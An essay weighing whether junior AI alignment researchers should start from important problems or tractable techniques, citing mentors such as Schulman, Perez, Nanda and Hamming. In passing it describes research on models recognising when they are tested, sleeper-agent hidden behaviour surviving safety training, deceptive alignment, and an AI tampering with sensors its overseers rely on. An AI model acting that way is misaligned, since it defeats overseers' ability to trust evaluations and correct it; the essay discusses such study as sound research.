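# Whether junior alignment researchers should start from important goals or tractable techniques

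## What are the two ways of choosing a first project?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes its work in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) as assessing whether such systems "reliably follow intended goals". Much of the field is experimental. Researchers write tests for deception or sabotage, try training methods that might remove bad behaviour, and study the internal computations of models. Newcomers often enter the field through a fellowship, in which they do research under an experienced mentor for weeks or months. One of the first things a fellow has to decide is what to work on.

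Some mentors tell newcomers to take a small, well-defined project that follows from a technique that works, because they will learn fastest that way. Others tell them to start from an important problem, because people who begin on unimportant problems tend to stay on them.

The best-known alignment fellowship is probably MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) reports over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors since late 2021. Its autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. Mentors mostly provide direction and criticism, and one tells applicants not to expect help with debugging code. Fellows' freedom to choose their project varies a lot. Mentors from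 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, while a biosecurity mentor offers wide latitude to anyone with a viable idea.

A researcher's first project deserves separate treatment partly because newcomers have little research taste, which is the ability to judge, before the work is done, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, John Schulman (2020) ranked this ability above technical skill and thought that researchers acquire it by watching over time which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. Someone in their first month has not had time to do this. One training programme does not seem to fix the problem either.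 Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort rated their own improvement in research taste at an average of 1.35 points out of ten, compared with 1.53 for depth of technical skill, although self-ratings are weak evidence.

Time is also short. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who mentors many fellows, thinks a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, because reading, meetings and learning the code take up all of that time. A full-time fellow can therefore take on only one project. Perez himself could spend a fifth of his time on a side project and switch to it once it looked better than his main one, but a newcomer with ten weeks usually can't.

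The fellow also needs something to show at the end. MATS offers a funded extension of six to twelve months, based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's milestones. Roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts received it, but a project with nothing to present by week ten is a poor choice. Pressure for visible output also distorts the choice of topic. In *Practicing AI research*, the AI researcher Jason Wei recalled that when he was starting out he wanted as many conference acceptances as possible, and he blames that aim for some incremental work he did in 2021.

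### Goal-first and technique-first

The usual way of describing the choice goes back to Schulman's guide, which he wrote at OpenAI in December 2017 for newcomers in its fellows programme and put on his website in January 2020. In what he called "idea-driven" research, you follow an area of the literature, read a paper that shows how to do X, and think of a way to do X better. In "goal-driven" research, you choose a new capability you want an AI system to have and solve the problems that stand in the way, trying existing methods first and inventing your own where those fall short.

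Schulman's example of a goal was to get a simulated 3D robot to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. His example of the other approach was the many researchers who tried to improve a method called Q-learning for Atari games after DeepMind had used it to teach a program to play them.

Schulman added that the two approaches are not mutually exclusive. Any subfield has goals of its own, such as detecting objects in images in computer vision, and an idea-driven project that improves a method also moves the subfield towards them. In that loose sense all research is goal-driven, so he defined a goal more narrowly. He meant something more specific than the aim of the whole subfield, and closer to "make X work for the first time" than to making X work better.

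The distinction is less obvious when doing research than when reading about it. In *Personal Research Goals*, Gordon, a PhD student, thanked Schulman for putting into words something Gordon had spent a year and a half of his doctorate working out. When Gordon then listed his own goals, he noticed that most of the problems he knew about had come from reading papers.

In an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez called the same two approaches "top down" and "bottom up". When he works top down, he picks a problem he wants to solve and then thinks of an approach. When he works bottom up, he notices that a technique seems to work, or that a model does something odd, and explores it with only a rough idea of how the result connects to anything larger. In a later comment he called the two "back-chaining" and "forward-chaining".

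These vocabularies are similar enough to share one pair of terms. A project is goal-first if the researcher names a problem to solve and then looks for a method. It is technique-first if a method, a result or an oddity suggests an experiment that the researcher can run now, and that starting point is the project's technical hook. The terms fit imperfectly because Schulman's idea-driven researcher starts from a paper, whereas Perez often starts by typing questions into a model, and asking a model a new question hardly counts as making X work better. Schulman's goals were also capabilities, and anyone can see whether a robot runs. Alignment goals are often the absence of something, such as a model that does not deceive its overseers, so it is much harder to tell whether a project has succeeded.

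Real projects mix the two. Perez chose adversarial robustness (keeping models safe from people who try to trick them into misbehaving) because he thought the problem was urgent. He then chose between retraining the model, monitoring its conversations and reading its internal states based on which gave the best early results. His interviewer Mikita Balesni, who works on tests for scheming, said he would still call that top-down, since the problem came first. That seems right. Schulman's work in the first half of his PhD was also goal-first, even though the goal, getting robots to handle rope and cloth, came from his adviser. A mentor can supply either a problem or a method, so the distinction depends on which came first in the reasoning.

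### Origin, importance and scope

People arguing about first projects tend to conflate three things: origin (whether the idea started from a problem or a technique), importance (how much it would matter if the project succeeded), and scope (whether the question is definite and small enough for this person to answer with the skill, time and computing power available). They use "technique-first" as if it meant small and trivial, and "goal-first" as if it meant grand and vague.

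People usually judge an alignment project's importance by its theory of change, the steps by which its result would make advanced AI safer. A fellow who builds a test for deception might argue that developers will run it before release, that it will catch some deceptive models, and that the developers will then fix or withhold them. Writing down these steps shows where the plan could fail.

MATS has graded projects on importance and scope, but not on whether the fellow began with a problem or a technique. The instructions for MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) give 20 points out of 100 for the threat the project addresses (including how important and feasible the proposed remedy is), 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for planned activities and outputs, including whether the fellow can finish them in the time available. But fellows hand in the plan some weeks into the programme, and a grader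 would have trouble telling whether a reason guided the choice or the fellow thought of it afterwards.

Four cases show how far the three can come apart.

- Perez wanted tests of whether models would express a desire for power or other worrying traits. He had contractors writing the test questions, with a turnaround of about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had a working set. The problem came first, and the step that cracked it took two days.
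- Gordon's list includes solving MNIST, a standard exercise in recognising handwritten digits, on a simulated quantum computer. That is a goal, and quite a specific one. He labelled it himself as more of a personal goal than a research milestone.
- Perez woke up one day wondering how a model would respond to a certain question about its own situation, tried it, and found the answer interesting enough to continue. He had not ranked the topic against others. But if a model can tell when it is being trained or tested, its good behaviour in tests may say little about its behaviour in use, and that bears on most of what alignment researchers measure.
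- Around the time of GPT-3, Perez spent a day or two checking whether language models could make use of written criticism given in the prompt. They could, and this led to a paper on training models with written feedback. The work grew out of an existing training method and a quick trial, and he still regards written feedback as a very important kind of human input.

Perez and Gordon judged the importance of these projects themselves, so the cases don't prove that the technique-first projects were valuable. They do show that how a project began doesn't determine how important or large it is. Perez has also done large goal-first work. Before the study of "sleeper agents", which found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which kind of failure the team should demonstrate.

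### A fellow with ten weeks

A fellow with ten weeks for a first project can start from a technique and ask, "What else can steering vectors do?" Or they can start from a goal and ask, "How can we stop models from behaving differently when they detect a test?"

A steering vector is a set of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's activations (the intermediate values it computes to produce the next word) to push its text towards some property. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made steering vectors by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023).

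Steering is a very attractive technique to start from. It needs no training run and as little as one pair of prompts, so a fellow could have a first result within days. There is also plenty left to learn about why it works better in some cases than others. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Braun found that steering works on average, but its effect varies from one input to the next and it is unreliable for many behaviours. It is more reliable when the activation differences from the training examples point in similar directions.

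The other question starts from the worry that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) omits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from a comparison of what models said about an attack with what they did, because the model was too aware of being in a simulation. The size of the problem depends on the model and the test. In the AI Security Institute's earlier case study, every model performed near chance when asked to distinguish records of its own tests from records of ordinary use.

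Neither question is well scoped. "What else?" has no natural end, so the fellow could steer one behaviour after another until December without learning anything that anyone else would want to know. "How can we stop it?" is a problem for a whole field, and a fellow could spend half the programme reading and still have no experiment. It is unclear whether the steering question is important until somebody says what the steering is for. The testing question is easier to justify, but being important doesn't make it answerable.

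The two questions can also lead a fellow to the same experiment, such as one by Heidari and colleagues. They built a steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Adding the vector in the evaluator direction made models more likely to remark that they were in a test, raising average scores by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering in the opposite direction did not consistently lower the scores, which were already close to zero without steering. The experiment shows some influence over what models say about being tested, but leaves open whether anyone can stop them from acting on the belief that they are being tested.

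Mentors think it matters where a fellow starts, even when the same experiment can be reached from both directions. Schulman recommends goal-driven research for most people, while Perez thinks the bottom-up approach is underrated in alignment, though less suited to a junior researcher who has no mentor to provide direction. Such advice rests on two claims about how a first project affects the researcher. The first is that skill grows fastest on technique-first work, where experiments give results quickly. The second, the persistence claim, is that researchers who begin on unimportant problems tend to keep working on them. Both could be true, since one concerns how people learn and the other what they get used to. A fellow who chooses a trivial first project loses ten weeks if the persistence claim is false, but could lose a good part of a career if it is true.

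## Why do some mentors say to start with a small, technique-led project?

Mentors who recommend a small technique-first project are mostly thinking about how people learn. Some of them don't mind if the project itself comes to nothing, as long as the newcomer comes out of it a better researcher. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Research is a bundle of skills, which range from debugging code to choosing a problem.
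- People learn a skill fastest when they soon find out whether they used it well.
- Someone who runs a small experiment often finds out within hours whether it worked. Someone who chooses a problem may wait years to find out whether it was worth choosing.
- So a newcomer should first learn to run and interpret experiments, and should borrow the problem.

Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), recommends starting with small, technique-led projects. He sorts research skills by how quickly feedback arrives and tells newcomers to learn the quick ones first. Feedback on research taste is among the slowest to arrive, so he thinks newcomers should mostly ignore taste at the start. If a project seems to need taste to get started, he says they should "cheat" by making a small extension to a published paper or asking a mentor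 for an idea. The first projects he recommends last one to five days each, and nobody else has to see the results.

In one of his exercises, the newcomer gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, uses them to make a happiness steering vector for a small model such as GPT-2, and asks another model to rate how happy the steered text seems. If the ratings don't go up, the newcomer can start looking for the mistake straight away. The exercise teaches them to extract activations, change them and measure the effect, though it won't make AI any safer. They will probably know by the evening whether they succeeded, but a fellow who chose to study deception can't find out that quickly whether it was a better topic than sabotage.

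Reimplementing a published paper has the same advantage. Even Schulman, who prefers goal-driven research, advises beginners to spend a lot of time reimplementing papers and comparing their results with the published ones. They get feedback sooner than in original research because they know what performance to aim for. Schulman also warns that a promising idea may not work at all if the researcher gets one detail wrong, so a beginner whose original experiment fails can't easily tell whether the idea or the code is at fault. In a reimplementation, it is more likely to be the code. He also sees no shame in borrowing problems, since ideas are easy to come by and the skill lies in choosing among them and executing well.

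Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, suggests that newcomers replicate a paper and then try to extend it by improving the technique. Many junior researchers want to do "conceptual research", but he tells them to assume it is useless until somebody turns it into code or theorems, and says they will have to do that themselves. He partly exempts threat modelling, the study of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. He also allows that senior researchers may be able to think mainly about high-level solutions, once hands-on work has given them the intuitions for it.

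### Testing before planning

In 2022, Lawrence Chan kept meeting newcomers who had read a few machine learning papers and were trying to combine several ideas they had just learned into an ambitious project. In *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, he writes that these newcomers tend to spend months on a detailed plan, then discover that the components don't work nearly as well as expected.

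A project is less likely to succeed the more methods it depends on. Suppose a plan needs four methods to work, and a newcomer has a 70% chance of getting each one to work. If the chances are independent, the whole plan works only 24% of the time. This is why Chan recommends reproducing each algorithm separately, starting with whatever is most likely to make the project fail. He also recommends replacing the difficult parts with something simpler. For example, someone studying debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, could first try the rules on human debaters.

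Chan learned this from two of his own early projects. Around the start of 2017, he spent a month, mostly on implementation details, working on a neural network that processed sentences as trees. He thinks he would have found out much sooner that the idea was bad if he had tried it on a few toy tasks. In the other project, he and his colleagues spent several months trying to learn people's values with Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to keep track of their own uncertainty. He had trusted the impressive papers about them. A few months later, a research engineer in the same group found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions.

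These are good reasons to test early, but they don't particularly favour technique-first projects. Chan's tree-shaped network began as an idea about a method, and he still lost a month on it. A goal-first researcher can just as easily test the least certain step of a plan in the first week.

Chan also described an opposite failure, in which a researcher trusts only experiments, stops asking why results occur, and ends up making small improvements to whatever is popular. He thought this was much rarer in the alignment community than planning for too long. But in December 2024 he wrote that he no longer actively recommended his own post, partly because alignment researchers had moved so far towards experiments. Anthropic had become the central place for them to work, and junior applicants knew they needed to produce machine learning results quickly to get hired there. A newcomer who hears the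 advice today may already be following it. Chan still stood by the core of the advice and said he would now add motivation as a reason for it, because most researchers need concrete results, even small ones, to keep going.

### Perez's one-day experiments

Perez applies the same thinking to choosing a topic. He told Balesni that for some projects he works out the theory of change along the way. He often gets from an idea to a result within a day, sometimes just by sending a model a few messages, so he loses little if the direction turns out to be unimportant. He also finds it hard to discuss in the abstract whether a direction matters, because so much depends on the details. A result gives people something to react to. He writes up the day's experiments and why he thinks they are relevant, sends the document to colleagues and others, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

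His warning signs for a project are mostly about time:

- If an experiment takes more than a day, he can't run it overnight and have feedback the next day. More than a week is worse.
- If the first experiment needs a month of preparation, he looks for a simpler one that would give a similar signal.

Perez allows exceptions for very good ideas. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may have been one. He guesses that OpenAI's alignment team worked on it for many person-months before running the first experiment. A newcomer who applied his warning signs strictly would have turned that project down.

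Perez checks whether a project is important once he has something to show people. He writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sends them to people whose judgement he respects. The most useful reply at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful.

Perez complains that many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, with the community's encouragement. Much of what they read criticises some research direction, so they find a convincing objection to every idea they had, lose heart, and decide they need one to three months to work out what to do. He would rather they start an hour-long fine-tuning run (extra training of an existing model) and talk to people in the meantime. He used to read for a month before a project himself, then gave up reading almost entirely. Now he first takes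 a quick look to see how much relevant work exists. For adversarial robustness, for example, there is a lot.

Perez also thinks output grows faster than working hours. If a first-time researcher produces almost nothing in 20 hours a week, working 30 gives them about ten useful hours. Working 60 would give them 40, or four times as many, and Perez expects an even larger gain because by then the researcher knows the whole codebase and has earlier experiments to build on. These are guesses from experience, and not everyone can or should work 60 hours a week. This reasoning also fits a little poorly with doing a string of tiny projects, because each new topic requires its own reading and code. Newcomers can get around this by running several small experiments on the same model with the same technique.

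In Schulman's experience, researchers fail more often by switching problems too frequently than by sticking with one too long, since the first results on a new idea usually disappoint. Nanda tells people who are exploring to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Nanda is talking about hours and Schulman about months. A fellow can abandon a dozen approaches in a week and still be working on the same question in week ten.

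Henry Sleight, the other interviewer and one of Perez's fellows, asked whether this way of working depends on having good intuitions about alignment. Perez said that was a fair point, but he didn't think his own intuitions were particularly strong. He knows roughly which areas people consider relevant, and working at Anthropic among people with reasonable intuitions draws him towards interesting problems.

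This makes Perez's caveat about junior researchers without a mentor a bigger concession than it sounds. He picks his topics from what people around him already think is important, then asks them what they think of the results, so he relies heavily on other people's taste. A newcomer who copies only the middle step, running quick experiments alone on whatever comes to mind, is using a quite different and probably much worse method.

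### Feasibility and interest

Biologists have a version of the same advice. Uri Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, compares problems by feasibility, measured in units such as the expected time to finish, and by interest, meaning how much the project should add to verifiable knowledge. A researcher can discard any problem that another beats on both. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, on which choosing a more interesting problem means accepting a less feasible one.

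Alon thinks the right balance between feasibility and interest depends on career stage. Beginning graduate students need an easy problem, because quick positive feedback builds their confidence. Their second problem can be more interesting. Postdocs have limited time and need projects that are both feasible and interesting, while someone starting a lab might take on a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

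Even for a beginner, Alon considers an easy problem a bad choice if an equally easy one would teach people more. Feasibility also depends on the researcher's skills and the lab's technology, so a problem that is out of reach in someone's first year may be manageable in their third.

Alon and Perez give nearly opposite advice on how long to spend choosing a project. New students and postdocs in Alon's lab must wait three months before committing to a problem, and they spend that time reading, discussing and planning, even though he knows they will be eager to start. The difference is probably due to how much time a bad choice wastes. Alon says a typical project takes years even when it looks doable in months, so a week spent choosing can save months later, whereas a bad choice might lose Perez only a day. If Alon's students spend three years on a project, three months is a twelfth of that,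 and the same share of a ten-week fellowship is about four working days.

Alon also uses "interest" to mean a scientist's own curiosity, which differs from what alignment researchers mean by importance. He suggests that scientists ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. That question may well help someone find a project they will enjoy for years, but it removes other people, and with them most of the reasons for working on AI safety.

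Not everyone moves along the front as Alon recommends. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* cites Zuckerman and Cole's finding that highly complex problems attract fewer researchers, but eminent ones, while rank-and-file researchers crowd into specialties with less complex problems. This doesn't show that an easy start keeps people on easy problems, because reputation also affects which problems a scientist can risk attempting, and some people may be better suited to less complex work.

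### Do the skills carry over?

None of these mentors offers data on whether people who start with small projects later do better on hard problems. They argue from experience, some of which suggests that skills transfer. While Schulman was trying to get a robot to tie knots, he had to work on trajectory optimisation, which means computing a good path of movement. When he later wanted a simulated robot to run, he chose a family of methods partly because he could use his strength in optimisation, and this led to the algorithms he is now best known for. But the knot-tying project was large and goal-first, so while it shows technical skill carrying over, it provides little evidence about small projects.

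Researchers can also be slow to apply a technique from one project to another. During an internship at DeepMind, Perez needed hard questions that people couldn't answer, and searched through large collections of Google queries until a colleague suggested having a language model write them. He was also late to try this for his power-seeking tests. In the later of the two projects, he didn't start with the technique even though he had already seen it work. He says that trying a language model first is now an instinct.

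The skills learned in a small, technique-led project probably transfer least to choosing research questions. Someone who reimplements a paper doesn't practice this, because the original researchers already chose the question. A fellow could become very good at making steering vectors and still not know how to test whether a model is hiding its aims. Perez himself says that quick experiments help less when a researcher is unsure what would be worth demonstrating.

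Slow feedback is also a reason to start choosing problems early, especially for someone who expects to need many rounds of practice. If it takes three years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, someone who first chooses one in their third year won't find out until their sixth.

Technique-first mentors can answer that people develop taste while working on problems someone else chose. To develop it faster, Schulman suggests reading papers critically, working in a group on similar topics, and thinking about why some ideas catch on while others are forgotten. A newcomer can do all of this without choosing their own project. Nanda recommends exercises that give quicker, indirect feedback on taste, and tells fellows to explain their mentor's reasoning back to the mentor and ask for corrections. Before each meeting, a fellow could also write down which experiment they expect the mentor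 to suggest next, and why. This teaches them to predict the mentor, which is only useful if the mentor has good taste. Nanda warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may not have good taste.

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort rated their own improvement in taste and in technical skill after a few months, and the two ratings differed by only 0.18 points out of ten. If taste grows much more slowly than technical skill, the gap should have been much larger. Perhaps taste grows faster than these mentors believe, but it seems more likely that fellows can't judge their own taste so soon, for the same reason that it is slow to learn.

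Another reason Nanda gives for newcomers not to rely entirely on their own judgement is that they often become confident in a research direction well before they learn not to be confident in bad ones. He thinks they can learn from pursuing such an idea once or twice and finding out that it was wrong, but they lose much less time doing this in a three-day project than in a ten-week one. So newcomers can reasonably let a mentor choose their main project for a while, but they should start practising the judgement needed to choose one straight away.

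### Does alignment lack ideas or execution?

One commenter on the interview objected that other people shouldn't copy how Perez chooses projects. In the commenter's view, he starts from what seems quick and easy and pays attention to what everyone else is talking about. The commenter expected this approach to produce publications reliably but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because someone else would probably have done something similar anyway and the work is unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it.

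Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He acknowledged that forward-chaining is controversial on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post their work, though less so among machine learning researchers. He guessed that part of the disagreement is over what holds alignment back. If the field lacks good ideas, working faster on the existing ones doesn't help much. Perez thinks there are some fairly promising agendas that hardly anyone is pursuing, and that somebody who works quickly and well could, for example, double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve.

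Doubling the work on an agenda is plausible when only a few people are working on it, but much less so in a crowded area. It also doesn't fully answer the commenter, since others might have done the same experiments a year later. Perez's contribution would then be getting the results a year earlier, which could still matter a lot if they arrive in time to affect how companies train their next models.

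"Ideas" is also ambiguous in this argument. Perez says people have talked about many areas of alignment for a long time without turning them into an experiment. These areas have ideas in the broad sense but no concrete project that a fellow could start right away. Chan similarly claimed in *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* that mechanistic interpretability had become so popular largely because Nanda and others had produced plenty of concrete project ideas and introductory material, whereas nobody had really done this for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide other aims. Turning a vague worry into a runnable experiment is a distinct skill, and someone who is good at it relieves shortages of both ideas and execution.

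Ready-made projects can also keep attracting people after the work has stopped being useful. Sparse autoencoders are tools that split a model's activations into parts that people can interpret more easily. Nanda now says that the many papers that made small improvements to them, or simply tried them on a new task, were a fad, and he worked on some of those papers. He wants people to start worrying about this soon after their first throwaway projects, but not during them. Nanda is one of the main advocates of starting small, so his criticism of his own field is a good reason to take the commenter's concern seriously.

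The objection that somebody else would have got the same results has less force against a first project. A fellow who reimplements a paper has no counterfactual effect on the field and isn't trying to have one, but this hardly matters if ten weeks of unoriginal work make them a competent researcher. The objection becomes serious if they choose their second and third projects the same way.

AI systems may also make research ideas much easier to execute. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and suggests using that work to help safely automate more conceptual research. If this is right, good ideas will become scarcer relative to execution, and the skills newcomers learn fastest may be among the first that AI systems take over, because quick feedback helps both newcomers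 and AI systems learn. But somebody would still have to notice when an automated experiment had gone wrong, and it is hard to see how they would learn to do that without running a fair number of experiments themselves.

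## Why do other mentors say to start from an important problem?

Schulman has seen exceptionally smart and hard-working people fail to do great research, and he thinks the main reason is that they work on unimportant problems. Mentors who recommend goal-first projects also worry that a newcomer could become very good at running experiments quickly and still spend years producing results that nobody needs.

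### Importance limits what a project can achieve

The best-known version of this argument comes from Hamming (1986), a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. In *You and Your Research*, he asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He had wondered about this since the Second World War, when he ran computing machines at Los Alamos for physicists such as Feynman and Fermi, and envied them.

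At Bell Labs, Hamming started having lunch with some chemists. He asked them what the important problems in their field were and, about a week later, which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. He had to eat elsewhere after that, but in the autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him he had thought about the question all summer. McCall soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again in scientific circles.

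Hamming thought it was obvious that people who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. Skill makes a project more likely to succeed, but even a perfect answer to a trivial question is worth little. Schulman tells researchers to ask whether a project could bring a 10% improvement or a tenfold one. He accepts small improvements as steps towards something larger. His example is the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton on recognising objects in photographs, which combined many small improvements, none of them radically new, into a result that surprised almost everyone.

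The evidence for all this is thin. McCall told Hamming that he hadn't changed his research, so any benefit he got from the question didn't come from switching to a better problem that summer. Hamming also learned much of what he knew from the lives of great scientists, and biographies rarely cover people who spent a career on a great problem without solving it. Schulman adds little independent support, since he recommends Hamming's talk to his readers and says his own guide covers similar topics.

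Hamming also uses "important" in an unusual way. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any amount of money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there. He says they aren't important problems, because a problem is only important if you have "a reasonable attack", meaning a plausible way to start solving it. His definition therefore combines how much a result would matter with whether anyone could get it. He adds that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. (By his own definition these problems aren't important yet, but it is clear enough what he means.)

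Two researchers can agree about which problem matters more and still be right to choose different ones, because their chances of success differ. As an invented example, suppose that solving a hard problem is worth 20 times as much as solving an easy one. An experienced researcher with a 10% chance on the hard problem and an 80% chance on the easy one should choose the hard one, which has an expected value of 2 compared with 0.8. A newcomer might have a 2% chance on the hard problem and a 60% chance on the easy one. For them the easy problem is better, at 0.6 compared with 0.4, even before counting what they would learn from finishing something.

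Hamming was mostly talking to established scientists, and he conceded that beginners may have no control over what they work on. He also thought that fame ruins scientists by making them unwilling to work on small problems, which often grow into large results. He believed this happened to Claude Shannon after Shannon created information theory.

Hamming once had to solve a military problem on an early digital computer, and he was getting the answer by what he considered a crummy method. Then he realised he could use the job to show that a digital machine could beat the best analog computers at the kind of problem they were suited to. He worked out an elegant method with a proper theory behind it, and people used it for years under his name. The answers were the same, but he thought he had turned trivial work into important work. A fellow whose mentor assigns a steering experiment could likewise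 ask what larger question the experiment might help to settle.

### Goals and originality

Schulman's other main reason for preferring goals is that researchers around the world read the same papers and so get similar ideas. Someone who starts from a recent technique runs a high risk of duplicating other people's work or seeing them publish first. He thinks some people can still make breakthroughs this way, but only if they understand the subject exceptionally well and see it differently from everyone else. Few newcomers do. Newcomers who start from a goal read the same papers with a different question in mind, and notice problems that other readers have no reason to think about.

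Hamming similarly warned that people who read all the time come to think the way others thought. He predicted that one very smart colleague at Bell Labs, who was always in the library and could supply references on anything, would never have a scientific effect named after him. Hamming recommended reading more to find problems than to find solutions. Once a problem is reasonably clear, he thought researchers should think about how they would solve it before looking at other people's answers, which they can only do if they have a problem.

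Schulman uses his own PhD as an example. In the first half, his adviser, Pieter Abbeel, had set the whole lab the goal of getting robots to handle rope and cloth. Schulman came to his own view that robots should learn to do this from human demonstrations. The knot-tying project involved a subproblem he hadn't expected, trajectory optimisation, and his work on it became the project's most influential product.

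In the second half he chose his own goal, the running robot. He decided to use policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the rule a robot uses to choose its actions so that it earns more reward. He was getting his first results when DeepMind's Atari work drew many researchers to Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided it wasn't a good approach for the locomotion tasks he was working on, so he stayed with policy gradients. This work led to three methods:

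- Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how much the robot's rule can change in one update, so that a single bad update doesn't ruin it.
- Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) gives a less noisy estimate of how much better an action was than expected.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which came later, is a simpler way to keep the updates small.

Schulman would probably have joined everyone else on Q-learning if he had only wanted to improve the most exciting recent method, but his goal gave him a reason to work on something else.

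This illustrates the argument well, but it is one career, and he chose to write about it after it had gone well. He doesn't discuss students who picked an unusual goal and made no progress. The first half of his PhD also complicates the argument a bit, because the whole lab shared that goal. His approach set him apart, along with a subproblem he discovered only by trying. A goal makes a researcher's questions unusual only if few other people have it, and a fellow who takes evaluation awareness from a mentor's list of urgent problems may find many others asking the same questions.

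Some of the benefits Schulman describes are also smaller in a ten-week project. He says a goal helps people stay motivated through the ups and downs of a long programme, but ten weeks is too short for many of these. He also says a goal lets a team divide up a problem, whereas idea-driven research suits "teams" of one or two, and many fellows work alone or with one other person.

Schulman also warns against taking a goal too literally, because there is usually some way to reach it that teaches nobody anything, such as programming the robot with facts about running. He did a little of this to get the first signs that his approach could work, but kept those facts out of the algorithm. In alignment, a fellow whose goal is to stop a model from lying in one test could reach it by training the model on that test, but they wouldn't learn whether the model had become more honest.

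### Streetlighting

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), John Wentworth, who has mentored fellows himself, claims that most alignment researchers now choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems stand between humanity and survival. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He links to other posts for the argument that most researchers do this, and tries to explain how a field full of people who want to prevent a catastrophe could end up this way.

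His explanation is mostly about selection. Alice and Bob are two imaginary computer science graduates who join a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets some toy results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. It is easy to see that he has made progress on something, but very hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer. After enough newcomers have gone through this, most of those left in the field are working on easy problems.

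This explanation is fairly plausible because it doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. Wentworth also acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, since selection would favour them whether or not they were.

He thinks individuals drift towards easy problems too. A third newcomer, Carol, is also working on eliciting latent knowledge when she realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People might then never notice that something had gone wrong, so they couldn't improve the system by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds she gets stuck, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she might justify this by adding an assumption that makes the problem simpler, or by saying that she is only trying to make near-term AI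 safe and that those systems will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, people like Carol just don't think about it, because their friends treat the work as useful.

One commenter asked whether this really happens, since people in the field get credit for pointing out important new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Someone else replied that it absolutely does. They claimed that five years earlier people had said almost openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else and seek funding for it as vaguely related to AI safety. But that describes a deliberate choice under financial and social pressure, which supports the story about Bob more than the one about Carol. The first commenter agreed that people sometimes choose problems largely for tractability, but still wasn't convinced that they flinch,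 and thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. Another commenter, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable things. These are impressions from different social circles, and the first commenter allowed that things might be very different among MATS fellows.

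The flinching story is also hard to test. Wentworth says people who flinch will always find a rationalisation, and will promptly find another if someone argues them out of the first. A researcher with a good reason for working on an easier problem would look the same to him. The selection story is easier to check because it predicts who stays in the field and what they work on.

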